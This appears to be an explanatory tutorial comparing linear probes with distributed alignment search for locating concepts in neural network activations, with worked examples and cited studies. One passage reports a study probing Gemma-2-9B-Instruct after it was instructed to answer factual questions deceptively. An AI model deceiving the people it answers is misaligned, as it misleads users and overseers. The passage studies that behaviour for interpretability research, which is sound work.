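# Subspaces Learned from Activation Swaps Compared with Linear Probes

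## Reading a concept and testing whether the network uses it

Interpretability is the study of what information a trained neural network holds at each stage of its computation and how that information shapes the output. Much of the work starts from a concept that people can name, such as the continent a city lies in, and looks for the part of the network that carries it. One common method is to fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the network's internal numbers. Another is to copy some of those numbers from one run of the network into another and check whether the output changes as expected for that concept. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses this copying for training, adjusting which part it copies until the network produces the expected output. A probe and DAS both produce a small set of directions in the same space, so researchers can compare their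 results directly.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a vector of numbers at each token position and updates it layer by layer. The vector at one layer and position is called an activation. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 entries.

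The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both read from the stream and add their output to it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer l as

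hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where h′ₗ is the stream after the attention module has added its part. Because layers only add, whatever an early layer writes stays available to every later one unless something cancels it. It also stays there if no later layer has any use for it.

A single entry of an activation seldom matches a concept. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so a concept may lie along any direction, meaning any fixed weighting of all the entries. If v is a unit vector, vᵀh is how far the activation h extends along v, and (vᵀh)v is the projection of h onto that direction. A subspace generalises this to k dimensions. If the columns of a matrix V are k mutually perpendicular unit vectors, the projection of h onto the subspace they span is VVᵀh. Every activation is the sum of this projection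 and a remainder, h − VVᵀh, which has no component in the subspace.

Linear probes and DAS in its usual form both rely on the hypothesis that networks store concepts along directions. Barez and colleagues treat this hypothesis as a useful approximation with known exceptions, such as features that spread over several interacting subspaces.

### What a probe can and cannot establish

To build a linear probe for "continent", a researcher freezes the network, runs it on many sentences about cities, records the activation h at each city's name, and pairs each activation with a label such as "Europe" or "Asia". Training then fits a weight matrix W and an offset b so that Wh + b, converted to probabilities, predicts the label. The rows of W span a subspace, and the prediction depends only on the part of the activation inside it. If the probe does well on cities left out of training, the continent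 is decodable, meaning that a linear map can extract it from the activation.

This procedure never uses the network's own output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method, because a probe fitted in a separate step can show that activations correlate with a property without showing that the property affects the network's predictions. Suppose one direction records the continent perfectly, but the weights of every later layer multiply that direction by zero. A probe would score 100%, but erasing the direction would not change any output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a small network in which a probe finds information that has, by construction, no causal role.

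A similar result occurs in networks that were not designed to produce it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. In one version of the task, all the main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They then used a small non-linear probe to test the encoders for tense on other sentences. For an encoder that averages the states of a recurrent network, the probe reached 82.8% accuracy after past-only training and 82.9% after training on an ordinary sample of the same size, where guessing gives 50%. Most of the tense information seems to have come from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier, because accuracy fell to 61.4% when the encoder started from random word vectors instead.

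A more direct check is to remove what the probe found and see whether the network suffers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a Google model that predicts words from their context. They fitted a linear probe, projected its directions out of the activations, fitted another probe to what remained, and went on until no linear probe beat guessing the commonest label. Two of their properties looked much alike to the probes:

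| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

Phrase boundaries are easy to decode from BERT's last layer, but BERT predicts words just as well after they are removed. When the word to predict was hidden from the model, removing them lowered its score by less than one point. The part-of-speech result is harder to interpret because the procedure removed 585 directions, most of the space, and removing that many random directions already does great damage. Barez and colleagues also point out that an unharmed output does not prove that the network ignores a property, since another copy of the information may survive elsewhere. Still, across the six properties in the study, probe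 accuracy did not predict how much removing a property hurt word prediction.

A network can also use information that probes recover only weakly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count objects. In its middle layers, probes on the activation at a single object recovered the count only weakly, yet copying that activation from a two-object picture into a one-object picture changed the network's count from one to two. In the final layers, probes on the same kind of position exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying had no effect. The network and its pictures of black rectangles are very simple, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a weak probe does not rule out use. We therefore need to define the two terms separately. Information is decodable if a classifier can recover it from the activation, and used if changing it changes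 the network's output.

Even where the network does use something at the probed site, a probe with a high score may have found a closely related property instead of the concept. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that in fact detects which word is present. The paper contrasts this kind of probing with the reverse, predicting activations from properties.

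The problem is acute for cities because a city's country determines its continent. A probe that detects the country, or just the city's name, can therefore predict the continent accurately.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

The alternative is to intervene on the network's activations. For example, the base input could be the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", which a competent model completes with "Europe", and the source input could be the sentence "Tokyo is a large city". If Paris were on Tokyo's continent but otherwise unchanged, the right completion would be "Asia". The base, the source and this expected output make up a counterfactual pair.

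An interchange intervention, or swap, tests this expectation. The researcher runs the source sentence and stores the activation at "Tokyo" in some layer. They then run the base prompt, replace all or part of the activation at "Paris" in the same layer with the stored values, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. Researchers also call this activation patching.

Whole-state patching replaces the entire activation. It requires no learning, and if the output changes to "Asia", something at this site helps determine the answer. But the patch doesn't show which part is responsible, because the activation at "Tokyo" may also carry the country, the language and much else. The same patch applied to "People in Paris speak" could well produce "Japanese".

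A subspace swap replaces less. With V as before, the new activation is

h_new = h_base + VVᵀ(h_source − h_base)

so the part inside the subspace comes from Tokyo and everything outside it stays with Paris. For a single direction this is the formula that Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, use: if Paris sits at 2 along v and Tokyo at −3, the swap adds −5 times v and touches nothing else.

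The Paris and Tokyo prompts come from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for separating the attributes of an entity. It tests the same swap on two prompts. If the answer to "Paris is in the continent of" changes from "Europe" to "Asia", that is evidence that the subspace carries the continent. The answer to "People in Paris speak" should remain "French"; if it becomes "Japanese", the subspace also carries the language. Both prompts are needed because whole-state patching may pass on the continent prompt, and a swap that does nothing passes on the language prompt. A method may also fail because the network stores the two attributes in a way that no subspace can separate, a possibility that Huang and colleagues do not rule out.

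Copying an activation from a real input has an advantage over setting it by hand, because the copied value is one the network actually produces. Most values one could choose by hand never occur, and the network's response to them is little evidence of how it normally works. However, only the swapped part is certain to occur. Combining Tokyo's coordinates inside the subspace with the rest of Paris's activation may create a vector that no sentence would produce.

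### Where the expected output comes from

For cities the expected answer is obvious. In general it comes from a high-level causal model, a small explicit program whose variables the network might compute. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network computes and stores the sum of the first two, then adds the third. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), setting the program's intermediate sum to its source value gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. If the network also outputs 12 after a swap at the proposed site, and its outputs continue to match the program's on other pairs, the site plays the role of that variable. The share of swaps on which the network and program give the same output is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

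The result of a swap can depend on what is swapped. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DAS, gives the example of a network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs, coded as 0 or 1, after a rotation by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the neurons sum to more than 1.8. On the base (0, 1), the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94. Taking p from the source (1, 1) should change the output to "true", but swapping only the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is "false". Undoing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, so the output is "true". This second swap works because the network represents p along a direction that involves both neurons.

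More than one explanation can get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched networks small enough to test every candidate. They found several incompatible algorithms with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, and several places in one network that fitted the same algorithm equally well. Larger networks leave more room for different explanations to score equally well.

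### From probing to training on swaps

Belinkov traces probing to papers from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors, and the method quickly spread to translation systems, sentence encoders and image networks. By 2018 some researchers were using probes to alter a network's states as well as decode them. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used a method from causal statistics. They kept the prompt "The nurse said that", set a chosen neuron or attention head to the value it takes when "man" replaces "nurse", and measured how much the odds of "he" against "she" changed. Causal abstraction, the framework behind the addition example, added an explicit program that predicts the result of every swap. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) then made agreement with the program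 a training objective and adjusted the network's weights to meet it. DAS keeps that objective but leaves the network's weights unchanged and trains the rotation that picks out the subspace.

This last step raises the main question of the comparison, which is whether training on swaps finds what a network uses better than fitting labels does. There is good reason to expect that it does, because a probe can score well using a direction that later layers ignore, whereas swapping that direction does not change the output and so does not improve the DAS objective. But the same objective also gives reason for doubt. Gradient descent may search thousands of dimensions for anything that turns "Europe" into "Asia", and what it finds may work by a route that the network does not use on ordinary sentences. DAS is also trained on the kind of test that researchers then use to grade it, while a probe is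 not. Emneby and colleagues make the cleanest comparison by using the same activations and the same target for both methods, so that only the fitting procedure differs.

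## How a linear probe chooses its direction, and how correlated attributes enter it

Researchers can fit a linear probe by several rules, which can give directions tens of degrees apart on the same activations and labels. The resulting probes may be almost equally accurate, but swapping along their directions transfers different information from one input to another.

### Four objectives

Take an attribute with two values, so that each activation hᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. Logistic regression, the usual choice, looks for a weight vector w and an offset b that minimise

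(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(wᵀhᵢ + b))) + τ‖w‖²

The first part is small when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. The second part, whose strength τ the researcher sets, keeps the weights small. When there are more dimensions than examples, some hyperplane almost always separates the two classes perfectly. In that case, as τ goes to zero, the direction of w approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples.

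The difference of class means is w = μ₊ − μ₋, the vector from the average activation of one class to the average of the other, and computing it requires no optimisation. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used it to find directions that separate true from false statements in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. It classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and interventions along its directions changed the output more.

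Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects this difference for the spread within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations around their own class mean. The correction lowers the weight on directions in which members of the same class already vary a lot. LDA maximises the distance between the projected class means relative to the spread around them, and it is the best possible classifier if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance.

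The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) comes from work on erasing concepts. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, train a classifier and a projection against each other. The projection removes k directions from every activation, and the classifier tries to predict the label from what remains. In the form that Huang and colleagues use for RAVEL, the objective is

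min over θ, max over W of Σᵢ CE(θᵀ(I − WᵀW)hᵢ, yᵢ)

The k rows of W are perpendicular unit vectors, θ holds the classifier's weights, and CE is cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to more than two labels. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss and W to raise it. The search is hard because averages of projections are not projections, so Ravfogel and colleagues allow such averages during training, which is why the name includes "relaxed". Huang and colleagues then use the span of W's rows as the attribute's subspace.

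For a two-valued attribute and k = 1, the unrelaxed version of RLAP's objective should select the difference between the two class means. *LEACE* (2023), another paper on concept erasure, proves that no linear predictor beats a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean, and the difference between two means is the only single direction whose removal makes them equal. The best direction to erase is therefore generally different from the best direction for prediction, as Ravfogel and colleagues also prove for linear regression. An attribute with six values can need up to five directions, because six class means can span five dimensions. If k is larger than necessary, the extra rows hardly affect the loss and the objective does not determine them.

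Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call objectives like these four representation-only because they do not account for an intervention's effect on the output.

### From a weight vector to a swap

Any of the resulting vectors can define a swap. Dividing w by its length gives a unit vector v, which replaces V in the swap formula from the previous section. The swap then adds (vᵀ(h_source − h_base))v to the base activation and does not use the offset b. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of grammatical tasks, uses this formula to put logistic probes, mean differences and LDA through the same test as DAS. For a probe with several rows, perpendicular unit vectors spanning those rows replace v.

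In this formula, v determines both how the swap measures the difference between source and base and the direction in which it moves the base activation. Classification uses only the measurement, so a vector that classifies well may still move the activation in the wrong direction.

### Two correlated attributes

Suppose a city's activation has two dimensions. The first coordinate is +1 for Europe and −1 for Asia. The second is +1 if the city's main language uses the Latin alphabet and −1 if it does not. Each coordinate also has independent, normally distributed noise with variance 0.25. Both values of each attribute are equally common, and the two attributes agree for nine cities in ten, so their correlation is 0.8. The direction that isolates the continent is (1, 0).

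The average European city is at 1 on the continent axis and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on the alphabet axis, and the average Asian city is at (−1, −0.8). The difference of means is therefore (2, 1.6), which is about 39 degrees off the continent axis.

LDA reduces the tilt by dividing each component of the mean difference by its variance within a class. Among European cities, the continent coordinate varies only through noise, so its variance is 0.25. The alphabet coordinate has a variance of 0.61, with 0.36 from the mixture of alphabets and 0.25 from noise. The resulting direction is (8, 2.62), about 18 degrees from the continent axis. The logistic direction has no equally simple formula, but it also tilts, because a Latin alphabet makes Europe nine times as likely as Asia and some weight on the alphabet axis therefore lowers the loss.

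Now take Tokyo, at (−1, −1), as the base. Jakarta, at (−1, +1), differs from it only in alphabet, so a swap for continent should have no effect. Athens, at (+1, −1), differs only in continent, so the swap should move the continent coordinate by the full 2 units. Leaving out the noise on these three cities, the movements are:

| Direction | Angle off the continent axis | Accuracy for continent | Movement with Jakarta as source | Movement with Athens as source |
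|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, RLAP | 39° | 96.0% | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| LDA | 18° | 98.5% | 0.59 | 1.81 |
| Continent axis | 0° | 97.7% | 0 | 2 |

A swap from Jakarta along the difference of means moves Tokyo almost halfway to Europe. If later layers respond only to the sign of the continent coordinate, this swap changes the answer to "Europe" about half of the time with the noise included, compared with about a fifth of the time for a swap along the LDA direction. A tilt of θ produces an unwanted movement of sin 2θ, so a tilt of only 5 degrees still produces a movement of 0.17.

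As the accuracy column shows, LDA classifies continents more accurately than the continent axis itself, because the alphabet provides extra evidence when noise obscures the continent. A researcher who chose between these two directions by held-out accuracy would therefore choose the one that mixes in the alphabet.

### Why probes use correlated features even when they gain nothing

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a maximum-margin probe can use correlated features even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly. They assume that the concept's features occupy their own dimensions and that other features cannot raise the accuracy. They start from a probe that uses only the concept's features and add a small weight on the correlated ones. If the correlated features also separate the examples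 nearest the boundary, this weight pushes those examples further away and widens the margin, so the maximum-margin probe must use the correlated features.

Kumar and colleagues tested the consequences with iterative null-space projection, the removal procedure behind amnesic probing. They began with classifiers that did not use the concept, so correct removal should have left them unharmed. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words. The procedure eventually reduced this classifier to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the training data, but not when they were uncorrelated. On two Twitter tasks, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping the procedure when accuracy first dropped did not solve the problem. On a synthetic task where the concept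 and task labels agreed for 80% of examples, changing the concept at that point altered the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the procedure began.

These results weaken the evidence from the removal tests in the previous section. When amnesic probing harms a model, the damage may come from correlated information removed along with the concept. This objection applies less to the result for phrase boundaries, because removing them did no harm.

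The scale of a feature also biases the probe. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the logistic objective in coordinates where every direction has variance one. The penalty on the weights becomes τ Σⱼ vⱼ²/λⱼ, where vⱼ is the weight along the j-th principal direction of the activations and λⱼ is the original variance there. Weight on a high-variance direction is therefore penalized less. In the paper's simulation, a correlated feature was five times as large as the true one and agreed with it in 90% of training examples. An ordinary probe classified most examples by the large feature and used noise dimensions to fit the exceptions, so it did badly on test data without the correlation. Rescaling the activations to equal variance in every direction before fitting (whitening) gave nearly perfect test accuracy,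 as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than examples.

Whitening removes the preference for large features but leaves the correlation in place. Holstege and colleagues derive a limit for the whitened maximum-margin probe. With the noise and correlation of the city example and both attributes on the same scale, their formula gives the correlated attribute about a third as much weight as the target, which is the same 18-degree tilt as LDA's.

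Uncorrelated attributes can also interfere if their axes are not perpendicular. Marks and Tegmark describe a truth direction that overlaps with the direction of an unrelated feature. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the unrelated feature, while the difference of means recovers the truth direction. But neither kind of vector gives a clean swap. Let the continent axis be (1, 0) and the alphabet axis (0.6, 0.8), with the two attributes uncorrelated. If the source differs only in alphabet, a swap along the continent axis moves the continent by 1.2 units. A swap along the direction perpendicular to the alphabet axis avoids this error, but if the source differs only in continent, it moves the alphabet by 1.2 units in the opposite direction to the continent. No swap that reads and writes along the same vector can avoid both errors.

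### What paired inputs change

The correlation in the city example comes from the data, so a researcher can remove it by choosing different data. If every European city in the training set is paired with an Asian city that has the same kind of alphabet, such as Paris with Jakarta and Athens with Tokyo, the alphabet coordinate has the same average in both classes and the difference of means is (2, 0). LDA, logistic regression and RLAP also put no weight on the alphabet axis, apart from sampling error. Their objectives are unchanged, but the alphabet no longer helps predict the continent.

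Such pairs are easy to build for grammar. Arora and colleagues fill sentence templates so that only one feature changes, as in "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which take "is" and "are". Because the rest of the sentence is identical, the distracting noun "senators" cannot become part of the direction for number.

Pairs also make the direction easier to find without labels. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) explains that subtracting one member of a pair from the other increases the variance along the direction in which the concept moves the activation and, in the ideal case, cancels everything else. Correlated features can cause an ordinary classification probe to choose a different direction.

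A looser form of pairing reverses a correlation in half of the data. For simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. After they inserted "not" into every statement, the correlation was −0.63. A probe trained on both sets can't do well by detecting probable text.

### What pairing cannot fix

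Some attributes cannot change without changing another. A city's country entails its continent, so any two cities on different continents are also in different countries, although cities such as Paris and Berlin differ in country and share a continent. If a network stored a separate direction for each country and nothing for continents, the average of the European directions would still differ from the average of the Asian ones, so a probe would find a "continent" direction that consists entirely of country information. RAVEL deliberately includes this pair of attributes, along with more loosely related pairs such as time zone and country, where Huang and colleagues note that one predicts the other without entailing it.

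Wording can have the same effect if it always changes with the concept. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) paired each of several hundred moral scenarios with two questions. One began "Given the social rule that", and the other asked the model to consider the outcomes for those involved, so the wording always changed with the style of reasoning. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, distinguished the two styles with 100% accuracy on new scenarios in the same templates. On 32 items with new phrasings, it got 19 right (59.4%), and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in five. Classifiers using only word counts also fell from 100% to 50% or less.

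Adding Shi's direction to the activations changed the model's judgments substantially, but this does not show whether the direction represents the style of reasoning or the phrases that signal it, because the model could respond this way to either. Only data in which the style and the phrases vary separately can distinguish the two.

A probe can also detect information that the network never uses, and better labels cannot solve this problem. Section 1 described encoders that still carried tense after training on a task where tense could not help. Ravichander and colleagues also tested a case in which the irrelevant property was pure noise. Their network had to decide whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings, regardless of the answer. A probe still detected the "c" well above chance, though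 less accurately when the encoder was smaller. There is no correlated attribute to remove by pairing examples in this case, because the probe correctly finds the property it was trained to find.

Later training can also make a model use information that was already decodable. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Decoded but Unused*, rewrote each of 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* in a sympathetic and a condemning version. They compared Google's Gemma-3-4B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Probes identified the version with 92% accuracy before tuning and 97% after. The verdict, measured as the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No", differed between versions by 0.04 before tuning (95% interval −0.09 to 0.16) and by 12.18 after. In the tuned model, copying the final token's activation at layer 20 from a condemning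 to a sympathetic version reproduced 89% of the natural difference, so that activation carried information that affected the verdict.

The two probe scores are close, but only the tuned model's verdicts depend on the framing. The result for the pretrained model covers only average yes-or-no verdicts, and that model may use the same information in other ways, such as to set the tone of a continuation.

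A probe direction that affects the output can still contain parts that do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a few active features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing sets that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. Some of this gap follows from the selection, since the researchers chose the shared features partly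 for their influence on the answer. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed, with 12.2% of answers changed for the shared features and 8.5% for those that ranked highly only for the probe. The latter still shifted the probe's score about five times as much as the shared features did.

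## How distributed alignment search learns a subspace from activation swaps

Distributed alignment search (DAS) takes its objective from an earlier method that trains the network's weights. DAS trains a subspace instead, so a good score means something different.

### Training the weights or training the subspace

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced the earlier method, interchange intervention training. It starts with a causal model and a fixed assignment of its variables to groups of neurons. Training swaps the activations of those neurons between two inputs, compares the network's output with the causal model's, and changes the network's weights to reduce the difference. If the loss reaches zero on every pair of inputs, the network implements the causal model at the assigned neurons.

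The paper's smallest example is a network with two hidden neurons that computes "p and q" correctly on all four inputs. If the first neuron stands for p and the second for q, there are 32 possible swaps, 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each neuron. The network disagrees with the program on six of these swaps. A single weight update, computed from one swap, removes all six disagreements and leaves the network's answers without swaps unchanged.

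A larger experiment compared this objective with label fitting. Each picture contained four handwritten digits, and the top left digit indicated which of the other three to report. The training set left out certain digits at each position to test whether the network had learned a general rule. One version used ordinary training. A second also trained linear classifiers to predict each digit from its quadrant of an early layer and used their errors to update the network's weights, which the paper likens to probing. Both versions scored 0% on the test, while interchange intervention training scored 93.9%. IIA is the share of swaps on which the network and the program agree. On the test set, it was 94.9% with interchange intervention training and 20.5% with the classifiers. Much of this gain depended on swaps between different positions, which exposed later layers to digits that the training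 pictures had left out at those positions. Without such swaps, test accuracy was 0.09%.

In these experiments, a high IIA reflects a structure that training put into the network. DAS freezes the weights and adjusts only the subspace, so a high IIA can be evidence of a structure that was already there. This evidence is weaker if the search for a subspace can produce a high IIA by itself.

### The algorithm

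The steps below use the continent example from Section 1.

1. Write a causal model. For "Paris is in the continent of", the program looks up the city's continent, stores it in a variable and outputs it.
2. Generate counterfactual pairs. Choose a base and a source input, set the program's variable to its value on the source, and record the program's output as the label. With Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source, the label is "Asia".
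3. Run the network on both inputs and store the activations h_base and h_source at the chosen site.
4. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix Q, which is random at first.
5. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
6. Multiply the result by Qᵀ to rotate it back, and put it in place of h_base.
7. Run the remaining layers and compute the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network now gives to the label.
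8. Pass the gradient back through the frozen layers to Q, update Q while keeping it a rotation, and continue with new pairs.

In the original method, the researcher chooses the layer, the position and k beforehand, and trains a separate rotation for each combination. Later variants learn some of these settings. Many studies also discard inputs that the network gets wrong, because its mistakes would make the labels unreliable. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) discards these inputs, then trains each subspace for only 100 steps, with four pairs per step.

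Only the first k rows of Q affect the swap. If W is the matrix of those rows, steps 4 to 6 reduce to

h_new = h_base + WᵀW(h_source − h_base)

which is the formula from Section 1 with Wᵀ in place of V. Huang and colleagues train W directly to avoid computing the full rotation. For Llama-2-7B, Q has 16.8 million entries, while W has 4,096 for each dimension of the subspace. The rows of W must stay perpendicular and of unit length. A single row of length two, for example, would multiply the transferred difference by four. Rotating the rows among themselves leaves WᵀW unchanged, so DAS determines a subspace but gives no meaning to the individual rows.

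The update in step 8 explains how DAS differs from a probe. For k = 1, let v be the direction, d = h_source − h_base the difference between the two activations, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to h_new. The gradient of the loss with respect to v is then

(vᵀd)g + (vᵀg)d

We can choose the sign of v so that vᵀd is positive. If the swap already lowers the loss, a gradient step then adds some of d and some of −g to v. The vector d contains every difference between the two inputs' activations at this site, and −g is the direction in which changing the activation makes the label more likely fastest. DAS therefore looks for a direction along which the inputs differ and to which the later layers respond. Fitting a probe uses nothing equivalent to g.

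*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* distinguishes two other vectors that researchers may want from a probe: the normal of the plane that separates two classes, and the translation that turns one member of a pair into the other. Logistic regression learns the normal, while a difference of means over matched pairs estimates the translation. A DAS direction can differ from both because it also depends on g.

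### Measuring agreement

After training the subspace, researchers report its IIA. The original definition averages over every ordered pair of inputs, but in practice researchers sample the pairs. If the base and source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and IIA becomes ordinary accuracy, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes.

How good a score is depends on which pairs are sampled. A swap that never changes the output still agrees with the program on every pair where the counterfactual answer equals the original one. For "p and q", swapping p should change the answer on only 4 of the 16 ordered pairs, so a swap that has no effect scores 75%. Geiger and colleagues balanced the two answers in their experiments.

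IIA also differs from the cross-entropy loss that DAS minimises. IIA counts only whether the target answer is the most probable one, whereas cross-entropy also depends on how probable that answer is.

### The AND network

The two hidden neurons in Geiger and colleagues' example are

h₁ = cos 20° · p − sin 20° · q
h₂ = sin 20° · p + cos 20° · q

and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. Section 1 showed that a swap meant for p can fail along the first neuron's axis and succeed once the rotation is undone.

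The correct direction for p is therefore 20 degrees from the first neuron's axis. DAS would have to find this angle from the outputs. The formula above gives the new outputs for a swap along any other direction. The table shows three pairs for which the answer after the swap should be "true", so their outputs should be positive. It also shows the IIA over all 16 ordered pairs.

| Angle of the swapped direction | Base (0, 1), source (1, 1) | Base (0, 1), source (1, 0) | Base (1, 1), source (1, 0) | IIA |
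|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (first neuron) | −0.26 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 15/16 |
| 10° | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 15/16 |
| 20° | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 16/16 |
| 32.5° | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.22 | 14/16 |

Suppose DAS trained on the first of these pairs alone. The two activations differ along the 20-degree direction, since only p changes. The output grows fastest along the 45-degree direction, since the output weights both neurons equally. DAS would learn the direction halfway between them, at 32.5 degrees, because swapping along it raises the output most, to 0.15. No ordinary input raises this network's output above 0.08, so the swap has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation, although it uses a less accurate direction for p.

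The other two pairs rule this direction out. In both, the source has q = 0, and a swap at 32.5 degrees carries part of that value into the base, which changes the answer to "false". Pairs whose source also differs in other variables are therefore useful for training, provided those variables affect the output.

Every angle from about 14 to 23 degrees gives an IIA of 100% on all 16 pairs, so a perfect score in this network shows only that the direction is within about six degrees of the correct angle, 20 degrees. Only the loss can distinguish between angles in that range, and its minimum depends on how the network converts its output into a probability. If the output is the log-odds of "true", the total cross-entropy is lowest near 10 degrees, where one pair is still wrong. If the log-odds are ten times the output, the minimum moves to about 16 degrees, where all 16 pairs are correct. In a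 space of thousands of dimensions, the direction can deviate in many more ways without changing any answer.

### The two original experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that compares relations. The network receives four objects, w, x, y and z, each represented by a random vector. The answer is "true" if w = x and y = z are both true or both false. The natural program computes the two equalities and then compares them. Two other programs solve the same task but store only one intermediate value, either the first equality or the identity of w.

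For the natural program, the researchers divided the rotated activation into two blocks, one for each equality, and took one or both blocks from different source inputs. The highest IIA across all sizes of network and subspace was as follows, where guessing gives about 0.50:

| Stored variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| First equality | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
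| Identity of w | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The first layer contains subspaces that act like the two equalities. The drop in later layers is expected if the network has combined them into the answer by then. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, eight dimensions for each equality gave the perfect score, and one dimension for each was enough to reach 0.88.

A brute-force search over groups of neighbouring neurons, which was far from exhaustive, reached an IIA of only 0.60. When the researchers replaced the learned rotation with the closest arrangement of individual neurons, IIA was 0.73, so there were better groups of neurons than the search had found. DAS scored clearly higher than both, which supports the idea that the relations lie along directions that mix neurons.

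The second experiment used BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. The sentences in each example differ in one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". Because every taxi is a car, the first entails the second. If both sentences contain "not", the answer reverses. The hypothesised program therefore stores whether the first word entails the second and whether the sentences are negated.

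The researchers searched the activation at the special token that BERT's classifier uses to produce its answer. At layer 9, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 1.00 with 256 dimensions for each variable and 0.96 with 64. The program fit poorly at layer 7, where IIA was at most 0.67, and the closest arrangement of individual neurons scored 0.51. The two 256-dimensional subspaces together fill two thirds of BERT's 768 dimensions, so the swaps replaced a large part of the activation.

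All these figures come from the pairs used to train the rotation, and each is the best of three runs. Overfitting is unlikely in the equality network, because a rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 adjustable angles and Geiger and colleagues trained it on 640,000 pairs. A rotation of BERT's 768 coordinates has about 295,000 angles, and the program with both variables had 24,000 training pairs, so a perfect score for BERT is weaker evidence that the same swap works on new sentences. The researchers plot accuracy on unseen pairs in an appendix, but the headline scores do not include it.

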